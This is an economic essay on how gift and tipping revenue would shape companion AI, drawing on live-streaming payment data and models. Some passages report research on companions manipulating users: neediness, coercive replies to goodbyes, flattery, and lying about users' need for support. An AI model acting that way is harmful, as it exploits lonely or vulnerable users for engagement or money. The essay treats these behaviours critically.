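# How virtual gifts and tipping would shape what companion AI is built to do

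## Virtual gifts, companion apps and what an AI's objective means

A virtual gift is a digital item, such as an animated rose or sports car, that a viewer buys with real money and sends to a performer during a live video broadcast. Sending one is a form of tipping, a voluntary payment beyond any fixed price. Chinese platforms built an industry on virtual gifts in the 2010s, and TikTok and YouTube later adopted them. The industry is still large. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with about 410 million daily users, took in RMB39.1 billion from live streaming in 2025, or 27.4% of its revenue, according to Kuaishou's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

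Companion AIs are conversational systems that companies sell for friendship, romance or companionship rather than for tasks. The user talks by text or voice with a character that has a name, a personality and often some record of earlier conversations. Some companion apps now sell virtual gifts for the character. If gifts paid for a companion, its maker would presumably build it to do whatever makes people give. That leaves open which traits make people give, and whether those traits also make people stay or do them any good.

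Engagement is the time, messages and visits that a user gives to a product, and it is separate from spending. One person can talk to a character every night for a year and pay nothing, while another spends hundreds of dollars in ten minutes. Companies track both. JOYY, which owns the streaming app Bigo Live, told investors on its call for the fourth quarter of 2025 that new AI features had raised "both engagement and payment efficiency". Average viewing time per user on Bigo Live had risen 5.6% in a quarter, while the number of paying users across the business had risen 1.5%. Payment is also far more concentrated than time. The industry uses a casino term, "whale", for a user in the small group that supplies most of a product's income.

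### One gift, from purchase to payout

YouTube's *Virtual items policy for viewers* describes a viewer who has 500 Jewels, the platform's in-app currency, and wants to send a gift that costs 1,000. The app offers the cheapest bundle that covers the gap, which is 700 Jewels for $9.99. After buying the bundle and sending the gift, the viewer has 200 Jewels left, which YouTube does not refund. An animation plays over the video, and the sender's name and photo may appear publicly in the live chat.

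The performer then reacts, and many viewers pay for that reaction. *You Watch, You Give, and You Engage* (2018), a study of live streaming in China, found that paid gifts helped viewers who wanted attention stand out from a flood of messages. One person told the researchers that a gift was "my special way of saying hi to the streamer". On YouTube, viewers can buy a Super Chat, a message that stays highlighted in the live chat for longer the more they pay. In *Turn fan love into instant support*, YouTube tells creators that they earn from Super Chat "by reacting, responding, and hyping contributors".

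Other viewers see the gift too. *I Love the Feeling of Being on Stage, but I Become Greedy* (Wang, Lee and Fu, 2019) describes the screen of Lang-Live, an Asian platform. The screen ranks the viewers present by how much they have given and lists gifts priced from one cent to about $3,700, three quarters of them under $30. A notice announces each sender, and an animation counts the repeats if someone sends the same gift several times in quick succession. So a gift to the performer also raises the sender's standing among the other viewers.

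Under YouTube's *Virtual Items Program Policies for Creators*, every two Jewels become one Ruby, and YouTube pays creators one cent per Ruby. The 1,000-Jewel gift therefore earns the creator $5.00. At the example bundle's price, 1,000 Jewels cost the viewer $14.27, so the creator receives about 35% and YouTube keeps about 65%. These shares apply only to that bundle. PPC Land's *Super Chat* notes that YouTube publishes no revenue share for gifts because Jewels have no single price. YouTube does publish a share for Super Chat, where creators receive 70% of net revenue. The two percentages are not exactly comparable because net revenue excludes sales taxes, but YouTube clearly keeps much more of each dollar spent on gifts than on Super Chat.

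TikTok runs a longer chain, from Coins to gifts to Diamonds to cash, and outsiders disagree about its cut. ADM+S Centre's *Research reveals the real cost of TikTok superstar economy* (2024) describes a joint investigation by an Australian research centre and the broadcaster ABC News, which observed one transaction in which TikTok kept 60%. NDTV's *TikTok Profits From Livestream Sex Shows Involving Children, Takes 70% Cut* relays a BBC investigation that put the cut at about 70%. The Utah Attorney General, who is suing the company, alleges that it takes "as much as" half. All of them may be right about the cases they saw, because TikTok does not describe the payout as a flat rate. According to TikTok's *Scaled LIVE rewards*, the company allocates Diamonds by the level of viewer engagement a broadcast receives, of which gifts are only one part, so a performer's income does not depend only on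 what viewers pay.

Many performers also answer to an agency, often called a guild. Wang and colleagues, drawing on earlier fieldwork in China, describe guilds that manage what streamers broadcast and pay them salaries based on the value of the gifts they bring in. The agency's share can be large. Creator Economy's *A Primer on China’s Live Streaming Market*, an undated post with figures from around 2017, describes one agency whose streamers kept about 20% after the agency and platform had taken their shares. On TikTok, agencies are paid from the platform's share instead, according to Marketing Edge's *A look at how TikTok Live is reshaping the creator economy*. Gizmodo reported that some agencies told the BBC their commission from TikTok depended on the gifts received and the length of the streams. An agency paid on those terms wants its performers to attract gifts and stream for long hours.

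### Gift battles

A gift battle is a timed contest between performers that the audience decides by spending. On TikTok it lasts five minutes. Two or four creators appear side by side and ask their own viewers for gifts, and the highest total wins. *The Gamified and Monetized Spectacle of TikTok Live Matches*, a student thesis, lists the game elements around the contest, including rankings, challenges and badges.

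The battle format changes what a gift means. Outside a battle, a viewer can send a rose at any time to say thanks or hello. During a battle, the same rose helps a team that may lose in ninety seconds, and a viewer who holds back lets down the other supporters and a performer they like. The time limit and the rival create pressure to give, so the performer does not have to be any more entertaining than before.

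The Australian researchers recorded the gifts that 84 leading streamers in Australia and New Zealand received over one month in late 2023. Up to 80% of those gifts arrived during battles, according to the ADM+S Centre. These streamers also spent more of their airtime in battles than outside them, so the figure does not show that a minute of battle brings in more than a minute of ordinary chat. It does show how thoroughly performers have organised their work around battles. The format does not require a human performer. An app could put a countdown next to an artificial character, or set two characters against each other, with very little new software.

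### Parasocial relationships, and a figure that answers

Viewers give to performers they feel close to. The usual term for that closeness, "para-social", comes from *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), in which the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio and television audiences came to feel that they knew an announcer or a quizmaster personally. One of their cases was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which an unseen woman spoke to each listener as if to a lover. She received thousands of letters, some with marriage proposals.

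Later researchers distinguish parasocial interactions from parasocial relationships. A parasocial interaction is the viewer's sense, during a single broadcast, that the figure is talking to them. A parasocial relationship is a lasting, largely one-sided bond in which the viewer thinks about the figure between broadcasts, looks forward to the next one and minds if it is cancelled. *Predictors of parasocial interaction and relationships in live streaming* (2021) criticized scholars' long-standing use of the two terms interchangeably and surveyed viewers about each separately. The streamer's characteristics were the most important predictors of both, although the viewer's own characteristics also mattered. The survey cannot establish causes, and it measured attachment, not spending. Still, the result matters for companion AI because the maker of an artificial character can change any of its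 characteristics.

In Horton and Wohl's account, the performer controlled the exchange, and the audience could only accept it or switch off. Live streaming gives viewers more of a part, because a streamer can read out a viewer's name and answer a question. But one streamer cannot answer four hundred viewers, so attention is scarce, and a gift is a way to buy some.

An AI companion answers every user at any hour and can bring up what the user said last week. The bond is no longer one-sided in the old sense, but it is still unequal, because a company sets the terms and can alter the character overnight. If the character already replies to everything, its attention is not scarce, and it is not clear what a gift would buy. A company that wanted gift income would have to give people another reason to pay. It could make the character thank givers especially warmly. It could also create artificial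 scarcity by limiting messages, locking scenes, or making the character act colder when no gift has come for a while. Nobody else sees a gift in a private chat, so giving one would not bring public status unless the app added a leaderboard.

### How a companion app can charge

Gifts are one of several ways to earn money from a companion, and most of the others reward something slightly different.

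| Way of charging | What the user gets | What raises income |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Access for a month or a year, often with extra features | New subscribers and renewals |
| Advertising | Free use, with adverts | Time and visits |
| In-app currency | Coins to spend on messages, calls, pictures or items | Purchases, and heavy use where each message has a price |
| Gifts to the character | An item that the character reacts to | Willingness to give, and to give again |
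| Card draws (gacha) | A random chance at outfits, scenes or cards of differing rarity | Repeated attempts at the rare item |
| Paid intimate content | Romantic or sexual messages, pictures or scenes | Wanting the next step enough to pay for it |

An app can combine several of these, and the others often rely on in-app currency, such as Jewels at YouTube. Gifts differ in that the buyer decides how much to pay. Lu, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *An investigation into factors affecting individuals' gifting intention in live streaming*, class gifting as close to "pay what you want" pricing, except that a paid gift always costs something. The most devoted user and the mildly curious one pay the same for a subscription, while a devoted user can spend any amount on gifts up to the platform's cap, if any. These caps can be high. YouTube lets a viewer spend up to $2,000 a day and $8,000 a week on Jewels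 and its other paid fan features.

The costs also differ from those of live streaming. A companion company acts as platform, agency and performer at once, so it has no streamer to pay and none who might refuse to do something for money. It does have to pay for inference, the computing needed to produce each reply. Long conversations that lead to no payment therefore lose money for an app that relies on gifts alone, while an app funded by advertising still earns some income from them.

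### Three meanings of "objective"

People who worry about what a companion AI is "designed to maximise" can mean any of three things. The first is the company's business target, such as monthly gift income after inference costs. The second is the training signal, the measure that engineers train the model to increase, such as user ratings, replies or return visits. The third is the character's resulting behaviour towards a user in a given conversation, such as flattery, sulking or effusive thanks.

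A company's business target, its training signal and its character's behaviour can differ. Gifts are rare compared with messages, so a company that wants gift income may find purchases too sparse to train on and use return visits instead. Its business target is then payment, its training signal is engagement, and the character will probably be better at bringing people back than at getting them to pay. A company can also easily end up with a character that tries to get gifts without ever training a model on spending data, because there are at least four ways the business target can shape the behaviour.

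The most discussed route is training on user data. The company records conversations and what each user did next, then trains a second model to predict that outcome from the text. It adjusts the companion so that its replies score higher on the prediction. If the outcome is a gift, the companion learns to give more of the replies that tend to come before gifts, whether those are good jokes or hints of loneliness. This can happen without any engineer knowing which replies those are. Because the biggest spenders send most of the gifts, their tastes have the most influence on the companion's replies.

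A company can select for gift income through A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without training the AI on spending. Suppose a company gives two versions of a character to 50,000 users each. People talk to both for equally long, but version B, which occasionally mentions a dress it would love to have, brings in 10% more gift money, nearly all of it from forty users. If the company judges the versions by income rather than time spent, it will release version B to everyone.

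Written character instructions take even less work to change. Most companions run on a general language model that receives a hidden text before each conversation, describing who the character is and how it behaves. Adding a single line about how the character treasures presents and brings them up later can produce that trait in an afternoon. The guilds that manage what human streamers do on air play a closely similar role to these instructions.

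Interface design can encourage gifts without changing the model's words. A gift button can appear just after a tender message, or an affection meter can fill when the user pays and drain when the user does not. The user may well experience the draining meter as the character's disappointment. Gift battles and the ranking systems that decide whom viewers see are also part of interface design. In its lawsuit, Utah quotes TikTok as acknowledging that the recommendation algorithm for live streams "prefers feeds with gifts" and that this "incentivizes sexual content", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *TikTok Live Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025). If that is accurate, nobody had to tell performers to be more sexual, because the ranking favoured streams that earned gifts and performers could see what earned them. An app that hosts thousands of user-made characters could create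 the same incentive by listing the highest-earning characters first.

Any of these routes can lead to the same behaviour, so some common assurances are less informative than they sound. "We do not train on purchases" may be true of a companion that begs for gifts, if the begging came from its instructions or was kept after a comparison test. A needy character also doesn't prove that anyone set out to earn money from neediness, since a model can pick up the trait from the fiction and chat logs in its training text. Talking to a companion shows how it behaves, but finding out why requires the company's test results, character instructions and definition of the training signal, and outsiders rarely see any of them.

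## Economic theory: which character traits gift income would reward

When a company tests changes to its character's manner and keeps the ones that raise profit, how it charges users determines whose reactions count. Let x stand for a trait, such as a needy manner. User i gives gᵢ(x) dollars in a month and talks for hᵢ(x) hours, and each hour costs the company c dollars in inference. Monthly profit, excluding costs that don't depend on the character's behavior, such as salaries, is as follows, where Σ means a sum over all users.

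| Source of income | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| Gifts | Σ gᵢ(x) − c × Σ hᵢ(x) |
| Subscriptions at price p | p × S(x) − c × Σ hᵢ(x), with S(x) subscribers |
| Advertising, sold by the user | b × A(x) − c × Σ hᵢ(x), with A(x) active users worth b each |
| Advertising, sold by the hour | a × Σ hᵢ(x) − c × Σ hᵢ(x), with each hour worth a |

Every row subtracts the same inference bill, so the difference lies in the first term. A subscription company counts its payers, and an advertising company counts everyone or counts their hours. A gift company adds up dollars, so each user matters in proportion to what they give:

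percentage change in gift income = Σ wᵢ × eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the percentage change in user i's spending, and wᵢ is the share of gift income that user i already supplied. The value of a trait is its average effect on users, weighted by their spending. If one user gives $500 a month and another gives $10, the first user's reaction counts fifty times as much. A percentage change is undefined for someone who has never given, so the company adds first gifts separately.

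*Exploring the Head Effect in Live Streaming Platforms* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) models a streamer's income as the number of viewers times the average revenue per viewer. This is suitable for studying why a few streamers draw most of the audience, but because it averages across viewers, it cannot explain why a performer might please ten viewers at the expense of a hundred.

### A needy companion with 1,000 users

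In an invented example, an app has 1,000 users. Ten are whales who give $500 a month each, 90 give $10 each, and 900 give nothing. The company makes the character needier, so that it talks about being lonely and asks whether the user still cares. The whales then give 20% more. Forty-five of the small givers and 100 of the non-payers find the new manner tiresome and leave.

| Way of charging | Monthly income before | With the needy manner | Change |
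|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | $5,900 | $6,450 | +9% |
| $10 subscription, same 100 payers | $1,000 | $550 | −45% |
| Advertising at $1 per user | $1,000 | $855 | −14.5% |
| Gifts, with neediness shown only to whales | $5,900 | $6,900 | +17% |

The trait raises revenue because the whales' extra $1,000 exceeds the $450 lost when small givers leave. Whales supplied 85% of the money, so total revenue rises even though spending falls by an average of 43% with each of the 100 payers counted equally. The company breaks even if whales give just 9% more, so it could badly overestimate their response and still gain revenue.

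The 20% is an assumption. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) gives one reason why neediness might keep some people using a companion. A companion that simulates distress appeals to the user's urge to look after it as well as their own wish for comfort, which makes leaving harder. This theory is about why people stay, and it does not establish that they pay more. The same arithmetic would reward a different trait, such as humor, if the biggest spenders preferred it.

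The last row of the table is the most profitable, but a human streamer could hardly achieve it because she has to behave the same way toward her whole audience. A companion talks to each user separately, so the company only has to know who the whales are, a problem game companies have worked on for years. *Customer Lifetime Value in Video Games Using Deep Learning and Parametric Models* (2018) tested ways of predicting how much each player would eventually spend, partly to spot whales as early as possible. The company might not need to identify them, since chatbots in training experiments have learned to treat a few susceptible users differently without being told to.

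### How long a whale stays

Monthly income doesn't show whether a trait will make users leave sooner. Suppose a whale would normally spend $500 a month for 12 months, but the needy manner raises that to $600 a month and makes them leave after 9. Their lifetime spending falls from $6,000 to $5,400. A patient company would reject the trait unless the whale stayed for at least 10 months.

An impatient company might choose differently, because later income is worth less to a firm that may not survive to collect it. In this example, the company would have to discount future income by about 8% for each month of delay before the needy manner became the better choice. That is far above any ordinary interest rate, but plausible for a start-up that could run out of money or lose its place in an app store. A short test can also lead a company to choose the needy manner, because a one-month comparison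 of two versions of the character would show the 20% rise and miss the early departures.

Experienced game designers know the problem. *Pay to (Not) Play* (Lundy, Raman and colleagues, 2023) quotes the lead of the mobile game Clash of Clans as saying that "retention always trumps monetization".

A patient company would also value people who have not paid yet. If one non-payer in a hundred eventually became a whale worth $6,000, each non-payer would be worth $60 on average. Driving off 100 of them would then cost $6,000 in future gifts, compared with a gain of $550 a month. The real loss would probably be smaller, since people who dislike a needy character are unlikely to become its biggest givers.

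But a company's patience protects users only from traits that make them leave. If neediness kept the whale spending $600 a month for 15 months, lifetime spending would rise to $9,000, and a patient company would make the companion needy whether or not the whale could afford the gifts.

### The cost of unpaid conversation

A companion AI company that relies on gifts makes more money from longer use only if the extra hours lead to extra gifts. A company that sells advertising by the hour makes more money from longer use provided the adverts earn more than the inference costs. Writers on companion AI often assume that more time means more money. On platforms such as Character.AI, according to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), "longer sessions, more messages, and deeper emotional dependence translate into more revenue".

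Suppose each of the 1,000 users talks for ten hours a month and an hour of inference costs five cents, for a total monthly bill of $500. Each non-payer costs the company 50 cents a month and brings in nothing, so the company gains when one leaves. The 145 departures save it $72.50 a month, which raises the benefit of the needy manner from $550 to $622.50 and lowers the rise in whale spending needed to break even from 9% to about 7.5%.

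Suppose another trait, such as a habit of ending every message with a question, doubles everyone's hours and leaves gifts unchanged. The gift company would lose $500 a month, while a company selling adverts at ten cents an hour would double its profit from $500 to $1,000. So the two companies would choose different characters, and the gift company's might well be less absorbing. The gift company would also have a reason to limit free messages, or to make the character brief with people who never give.

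How much this matters depends on the price of inference. The gift company wants conversation to continue until another hour would bring in only enough gift income to cover its inference cost. At five cents an hour, one $5 gift covers 100 hours of talk, so the company can afford a lot of conversation in the hope that some of it leads to a gift. As inference gets cheaper, the company has less reason to cut conversations short.

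Recent formal work on AI pricing has dealt mainly with advertising and subscriptions, as in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI answer service that chooses whether to show a user answers with or without adverts. When a user is close to subscribing, the case for showing the advert-free answer that would persuade them to pay is stronger if free users cost more to serve, and weaker if subscribers do. Companion companies face a similar choice, since many sell subscriptions or premium features rather than advertising, according to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). Once a subscriber has paid for the month, each further hour of use only adds to the company's costs unless it makes renewal more likely.

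### Rewarding what the company can measure

A company may want its companion to be good for people and still reward its staff for gifts, because it can count gifts every day but has no daily measure of users' wellbeing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the classic account of this problem. An employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them, and the worker has limited attention. A bonus for the measured task then draws attention away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill what the exam covers and neglect students' curiosity and writing.

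In their model, the best contract can be a flat wage, even when one task can be measured accurately and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus for it. The harder it is to measure the neglected task, the weaker the bonus on the measured one should be. The employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, or forbid certain activities. A companion company following this advice would not tie the pay of the people who write the character to gift income. It might leave gift sales to a separate team and forbid the character to mention gifts.

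However, the employer in the model also benefits from the unmeasured work. A company that cares only about gift income loses nothing when its character neglects a user's wellbeing, unless the user leaves, so it has no reason to weaken the bonus. The theory fits better if the public is the employer and the company is the worker, which makes it an argument for rules imposed from outside the company. The theory also assumes that the tasks compete, which they can do even though software does not tire, because a single reply can hardly urge a lonely user to see a friend and also keep him in the chat to buy a virtual rose.

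### Whether paying shows that the user benefits

Gifts are voluntary, so a defender of gift income can argue that the biggest spenders count for more because the companion is worth more to them. This argument infers what people want from what they choose, which economists call "revealed preference". Payment is arguably better evidence than time spent in the app, since people leave an app open out of boredom but rarely spend $500 a month without noticing. But spending reflects wealth as well as enjoyment, so a student who gives $10 may enjoy the companion more than a banker who gives $500.

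The inference can also fail because people do not always choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this for time spent on an app, in a model where the company wants only to make its users happy. Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting, which happens with probability m, the content's "moreishness". The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app and takes over when an item isn't tempting.

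The thoughtful self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the worth of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, a user who faces no temptation consumes ten items on average and gets a benefit of 10. Raising m to 0.9 lengthens the average session to 19 items and cuts the benefit to 1. When m reaches 10/11, the session is 20 items long, twice the original length, and the benefit is zero. Beyond that, the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit.

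More moreish content can also be better content, in which case the benefit to users rises with session length, up to a point. A company that sees only session length cannot tell whether this is the case.

The model doesn't include money, but the same doubt applies to gifts. Someone who decides on a Sunday afternoon to give a favourite character $20 a month is making a thoughtful choice, while someone who taps the gift button under a tearful message at two in the morning, using coins bought weeks earlier, may be acting on impulse. The company's accounts record both gifts as income. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use other data to tell good engagement from bad. A gift company could do this by asking givers a week later whether they were glad they gave.

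A user may also pay for comfort that they do not need. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional-support chatbot whose developer wants people to keep talking. A user needs support with probability n, and will talk only if they think the chance that they need it is at least t. The chatbot can detect whether they need it. The policy that keeps the most users talking is to tell the truth to everyone who needs support, and to tell some of those who are fine that they are not. The chatbot misleads each user who is fine with probability n/(1 − n) × (1 − t)/t. If n is 30% and t is 50%, it misleads 43% of the people who are fine, and 60% of all users keep talking.

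Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception leaves the user's average payoff unchanged, but their baseline is a user who learns nothing from the chatbot. In the example above, that user and one whose chatbot sometimes lies both have a payoff of 0.35. Under the same assumptions, a chatbot that always told the truth would give the user 0.50, so the lies cancel the whole benefit of honest advice.

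Users who can accurately judge how they are doing are harder to fool. If a user's judgment is right 75% of the time, the chatbot can lie only a third as often. The model is about engagement and does not include prices, but a company that sold comfort through gifts would have a similar reason to exaggerate how much users need it.

### Whales who pay for everyone else

In the hypothetical app, 900 people use a companion for free because others pay. If the heavy spenders are well off and happy with what they get, this is a good arrangement, and a $10 subscription would end it.

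*Monetizing digital content with network effects* (Meisner and Pillath, 2024) shows that voluntary payments can be the most profitable way to sell something and can also help it get made. Suppose a streamer needs $100 to put on a show for a handful of fans. The keenest fan has a reason to pay more than the others for the same show, because it might not happen otherwise. Tips on top of a subscription, as on Twitch and OnlyFans, let that fan do so. With a large audience, one person's money hardly affects whether the show goes ahead, and a fixed price becomes the most profitable option. A companion app with millions of users is much closer to the large audience, so this argument supports tipping a small streamer better than it supports selling virtual roses for a mass-market character.

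Mobile games are a closer comparison. Lundy and colleagues model games in which players must wait for a timer or pay to skip it. Players value an achievement more if it seems hard to get, so cheap skips make it less valuable to everyone. A high price that only a few heavy spenders ("whales") will pay can produce both high income and high average satisfaction. A companion could work the same way if its affection grew over several weeks and users had to pay a lot to speed that up.

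The comparison has limits. Players value these games partly because they can show others that they did the work, but nobody else sees a private chat. The model also assumes that players buy a skip only when it leaves them better off, which critics of whale spending doubt. And it covers paying to avoid waiting, whereas someone who sends a gift may be paying to please the character.

### Reputation and competition

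A character that begs could damage its maker's reputation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that needy or coercive replies to a user's goodbye caused a backlash, while subtler ones prolonged the conversation without people noticing the manipulation. Concern for reputation may therefore discourage crude begging more than it discourages subtle pressure.

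The evidence of restraint is better for flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 language models from 17 companies for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and side with them. All the models showed some sycophancy, but it did not trend upward after 2024. People who talked to a chatbot made deliberately more sycophantic found it slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be chance.

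The study's participants wanted advice on decisions, and a lonely person may want praise more. The study also gave each participant equal weight, while a gift company weights users by spending. Users could mildly dislike praise on average even while ten of the biggest spenders love it.

Concern for reputation can even encourage flattery. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants users to believe its AI is as accurate as advertised. Users are more likely to check an answer that surprises them, so the company can gain by deploying an AI that slants its answers towards what users already believe. The effect varies by topic and disappears where the AI really is as accurate as advertised.

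Competition does not always make products better for users. In *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall but makes each extra minute on it more appealing. In the main model, platforms earn money from attention, and people can use several at once. Users with alternatives can refuse to join a bad service, which pushes platforms to be less addictive. But users who have joined several give the most time to the most addictive one, which pushes platforms to be more addictive.

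The effect of competition depends on how much attention people have to spare. If they have very little, a monopolist already gets all of it and gains nothing from addictive features, whereas two rivals compete for it with such features and leave the user worse off. If attention is plentiful, competition makes the services less addictive. The result also changes if people can join only one platform, because they would choose one with no addictive features. This might apply to people who are choosing their first companion and expect to stay loyal to it.

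Ichihashi and Kim also consider platforms that charge a flat price for joining. These platforms gain nothing from extra attention, so they set addictiveness to zero. Users are not always better off, because the price can outweigh the harm the addictive features would have done. A monthly subscription is fairly close to this case, although the company still needs users to renew. Gifts are further from it because, like advertising income, they depend on what the user does after joining, which gives the company a reason to influence the user in every conversation. The model has only one typical consumer, so it leaves open how much of that pressure would fall on the heaviest spenders.

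Competition may help the biggest spenders least. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that when cheap open-source models enter the market, the users who value AI least will switch to them and those who value it most will stay with premium products. The established company then cuts its prices mainly for the people in between. That analysis covers AI services in general. On a companion app, the biggest spenders have a further reason to stay, because a cheaper rival can't offer the character they have been talking to for a year.

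## Who gives, how much and why: payment records and surveys

In the invented app with 1,000 users, ten whales supplied 85% of the income, so their reactions counted most. Real payment records suggest that such a split is realistic, but they come from live streams with human performers and contain almost no information about whether the givers were rich, lonely or sorry afterwards. Surveys cover feelings and motives but include very few of the biggest spenders.

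### Super Chats to virtual YouTubers

YouTube shows the price of every Super Chat beside the sender's name, so outsiders can add up what each fan has spent. Zhao, Diep and colleagues (2025), in *Who Reaps All the Superchats?*, did this for virtual YouTubers (VTubers), human performers who appear on screen as animated characters. VTuber fans are a closer comparison for companion AI users than an ordinary streamer's fans are, because they pay a character with a drawn face and an invented personality, although a human still does the talking.

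Zhao and colleagues started from a fan-edited list and collected the public chat records of 1,923 VTubers from early 2017 to July 2023, covering more than a million hours of streaming. They converted payments in 61 currencies to dollars at the day's exchange rate and totalled them for each sender.

The records contain 6.75 million people who wrote at least one chat message. Of these, 7.96%, or about 537,000, sent at least one Super Chat, and 12.65% bought a monthly channel membership at some point. More than 80% spent nothing. People who watched without typing don't appear in the records, so the share of all viewers who pay must be lower, perhaps much lower. The records also exclude money and presents sent outside the platform. In the survey of Chinese viewers in *You Watch, You Give, and You Engage*, 51% of respondents had also rewarded streamers in other ways, such as bank-style transfers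 or presents sent by post.

Zhao and colleagues used a Gini index to measure how unevenly each VTuber's senders paid. If the senders fall into two groups and everyone within a group pays the same, the index is the higher-paying group's share of the money minus its share of the senders. It is 0.6 if a tenth of the senders supply 70% of the money, and 0.8 if they supply 90%. For most VTubers the index was around 0.6 or higher. It rose with the number of senders and levelled off between 0.8 and 0.9. The 100 payers in the invented app have an index of 0.75, which would not be unusual for these VTubers.

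Zhao and colleagues suggest that the index rises because a larger fan base includes people from more countries and with a wider range of incomes. Some of the rise is arithmetic, because with n senders the index cannot exceed (n − 1)/n. A channel with three senders cannot go above 0.67, even if one of them pays for nearly everything. The figures for the largest channels are therefore the most informative, especially since a mass-market companion would have far more payers than a small VTuber.

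All these figures exclude people who paid nothing. If a fraction f of a group pays and the index among payers is G, the index for the whole group is 1 − f(1 − G). The median VTuber received Super Chats from 5% of the people in the chat. If the index among those senders were 0.8, the index for everyone in the chat would be 0.99.

Inequality among performers is separate from inequality among givers. A performer could earn a lot from a million fans who each gave a dollar, or earn little and get all of it from one patron. Zhao and colleagues found that the inequality index for VTubers' incomes rose from about 0.60 in 2018 to 0.75 in 2023. VTubers took in a mean of $2,667 a month and a median of $127, and a quarter never received a Super Chat. For an app with thousands of characters, inequality among characters affects which ones the company promotes, while inequality among givers affects whose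 tastes each character has to satisfy.

The VTuber records also allow a rare comparison of payment with time. Zhao and colleagues counted viewers as loyal if they had chatted in at least half of a VTuber's streams for two months in a row. A median of 14% of loyal viewers sent Super Chats, nearly three times the share among everyone in the chat. Loyal viewers also gave more in total, mainly because they gave more often. Their individual Super Chats were worth about as much as anyone else's, and most cost between $1 and $10.

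The pattern reversed between performers. VTubers at the two largest agencies, Hololive and Nijisanji, had a higher share of viewers who paid and a lower share of loyal viewers than independent VTubers did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small performers have time to talk with their viewers, while agencies train their performers to attract payment. Fame could also explain the difference, since a famous character draws many casual visitors, who lower the share of loyal viewers.

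### One month of gifts on TikTok

The Australian investigation of TikTok recorded $1.9 million (presumably Australian dollars) in gifts to its 84 streamers during the month, according to the ADM+S Centre. The top spender gave $50,000, or 2.6% of the total. Because up to 80% of the gifts came during battles, these totals may be a poor guide to how much people give in a quiet conversation.

The investigators' software recorded $27,000 in gifts from the sixth-highest spender. He then shared his full TikTok purchase history, which showed that he had spent more than $300,000 that month, including $30,000 in a single night. The software had recorded only about 9% of his spending, presumably because most of it went to streamers outside the sample. He spent nearly five times as much as the sample's highest-earning streamer, who made almost $64,000 that month.

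His case shows how badly a record organized by performer can underestimate a whale's spending. The VTuber indexes have the same weakness, because Zhao and colleagues calculated them separately for each performer, so someone who pays ten performers counts as ten moderate givers. However, more than half of the VTubers' paying members only ever joined one channel. A companion company would know more than either group of researchers, since it can see everything a user spends on all its characters, though not what they spend on a rival app.

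### Paying users in company accounts

Companies that live on gifts publish how many people pay, though not how unequally. The table compares three services with the VTuber records.

| Service | Payers | Users | Payers as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DouYu live streaming, second quarter of 2026 | 2.3 million | 45.4 million a month | 5% |
| DouYu voice chat, second quarter of 2026 | 66,200 | 314,300 a month | 21% |
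| JOYY, third quarter of 2025 | 1.50 million | 266.2 million a month | 0.6% |
| VTubers on YouTube, 2017 to 2023 | 537,000 | 6.75 million who chatted | 8% |

The live-streaming figures in the first row come from DouYu (2026), a Chinese company known mainly for video game streams. The voice-chat figures come from KrASIA's *Douyu’s Q2 revenue rises 19.4% sequentially as newer business lines gain share*. DouYu's live-streaming payers are people who paid at any time in the quarter, while its voice-chat payers are a monthly average. JOYY (2025) counts payers only at BIGO, its main live-streaming business, but counts users across all its social apps, so its 0.6% is too low for live streaming alone. Even so, only a small minority of users pay on the large streaming services.

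DouYu's voice-chat service, where people come to socialise, is arguably closer to a companion app than a video game broadcast is. It has far fewer users than live streaming, but it took in RMB272.3 million in the quarter, or about RMB866 for each monthly user. Live streaming brought in RMB503.0 million, according to DouYu, or about RMB11 for each monthly user. Conversation may be easier to charge for than entertainment, or voice chat may attract people who already intend to pay for company. If the second explanation is right, moving a streaming audience to voice chat would not raise their spending.

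The average payer on DouYu's live streams spent RMB283 in the quarter, or about $42, but most payers may have spent far less. If a tenth of the payers supplied 90% of the money, as in the simple case with a Gini index of 0.8, each payer in that tenth would have spent about RMB2,550 and each of the others about RMB31.

Audience size and the number of payers do not always rise and fall together. In the last quarter of 2025, DouYu's monthly mobile users fell by nearly a tenth, from 30.5 million to 27.6 million, while the number of payers held steady. The company had cut costs and run fewer events, which put off casual viewers more than committed ones. By the second quarter of 2026, payers were also down on the year before, and live-streaming revenue had dropped by 13%. That would fit the idea that some casual viewers later become payers, but DouYu attributed the decline to weak consumer spending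 and changes in its promotions. The number of payers has fallen further since 2021. According to Zhang (2022), in *Understanding gift-giving in game live streaming on Douyu*, 7.3 million DouYu viewers sent gifts in the last quarter of that year, about three times the number of payers in 2026.

Gift income can also grow because more people give. *欢聚集团2026年Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that JOYY's live-streaming revenue and core paying users both rose by 8.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its total audience rose by 4.7%. Revenue per payer therefore barely changed, and the growth came from more people paying.

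### Whether whales can afford it

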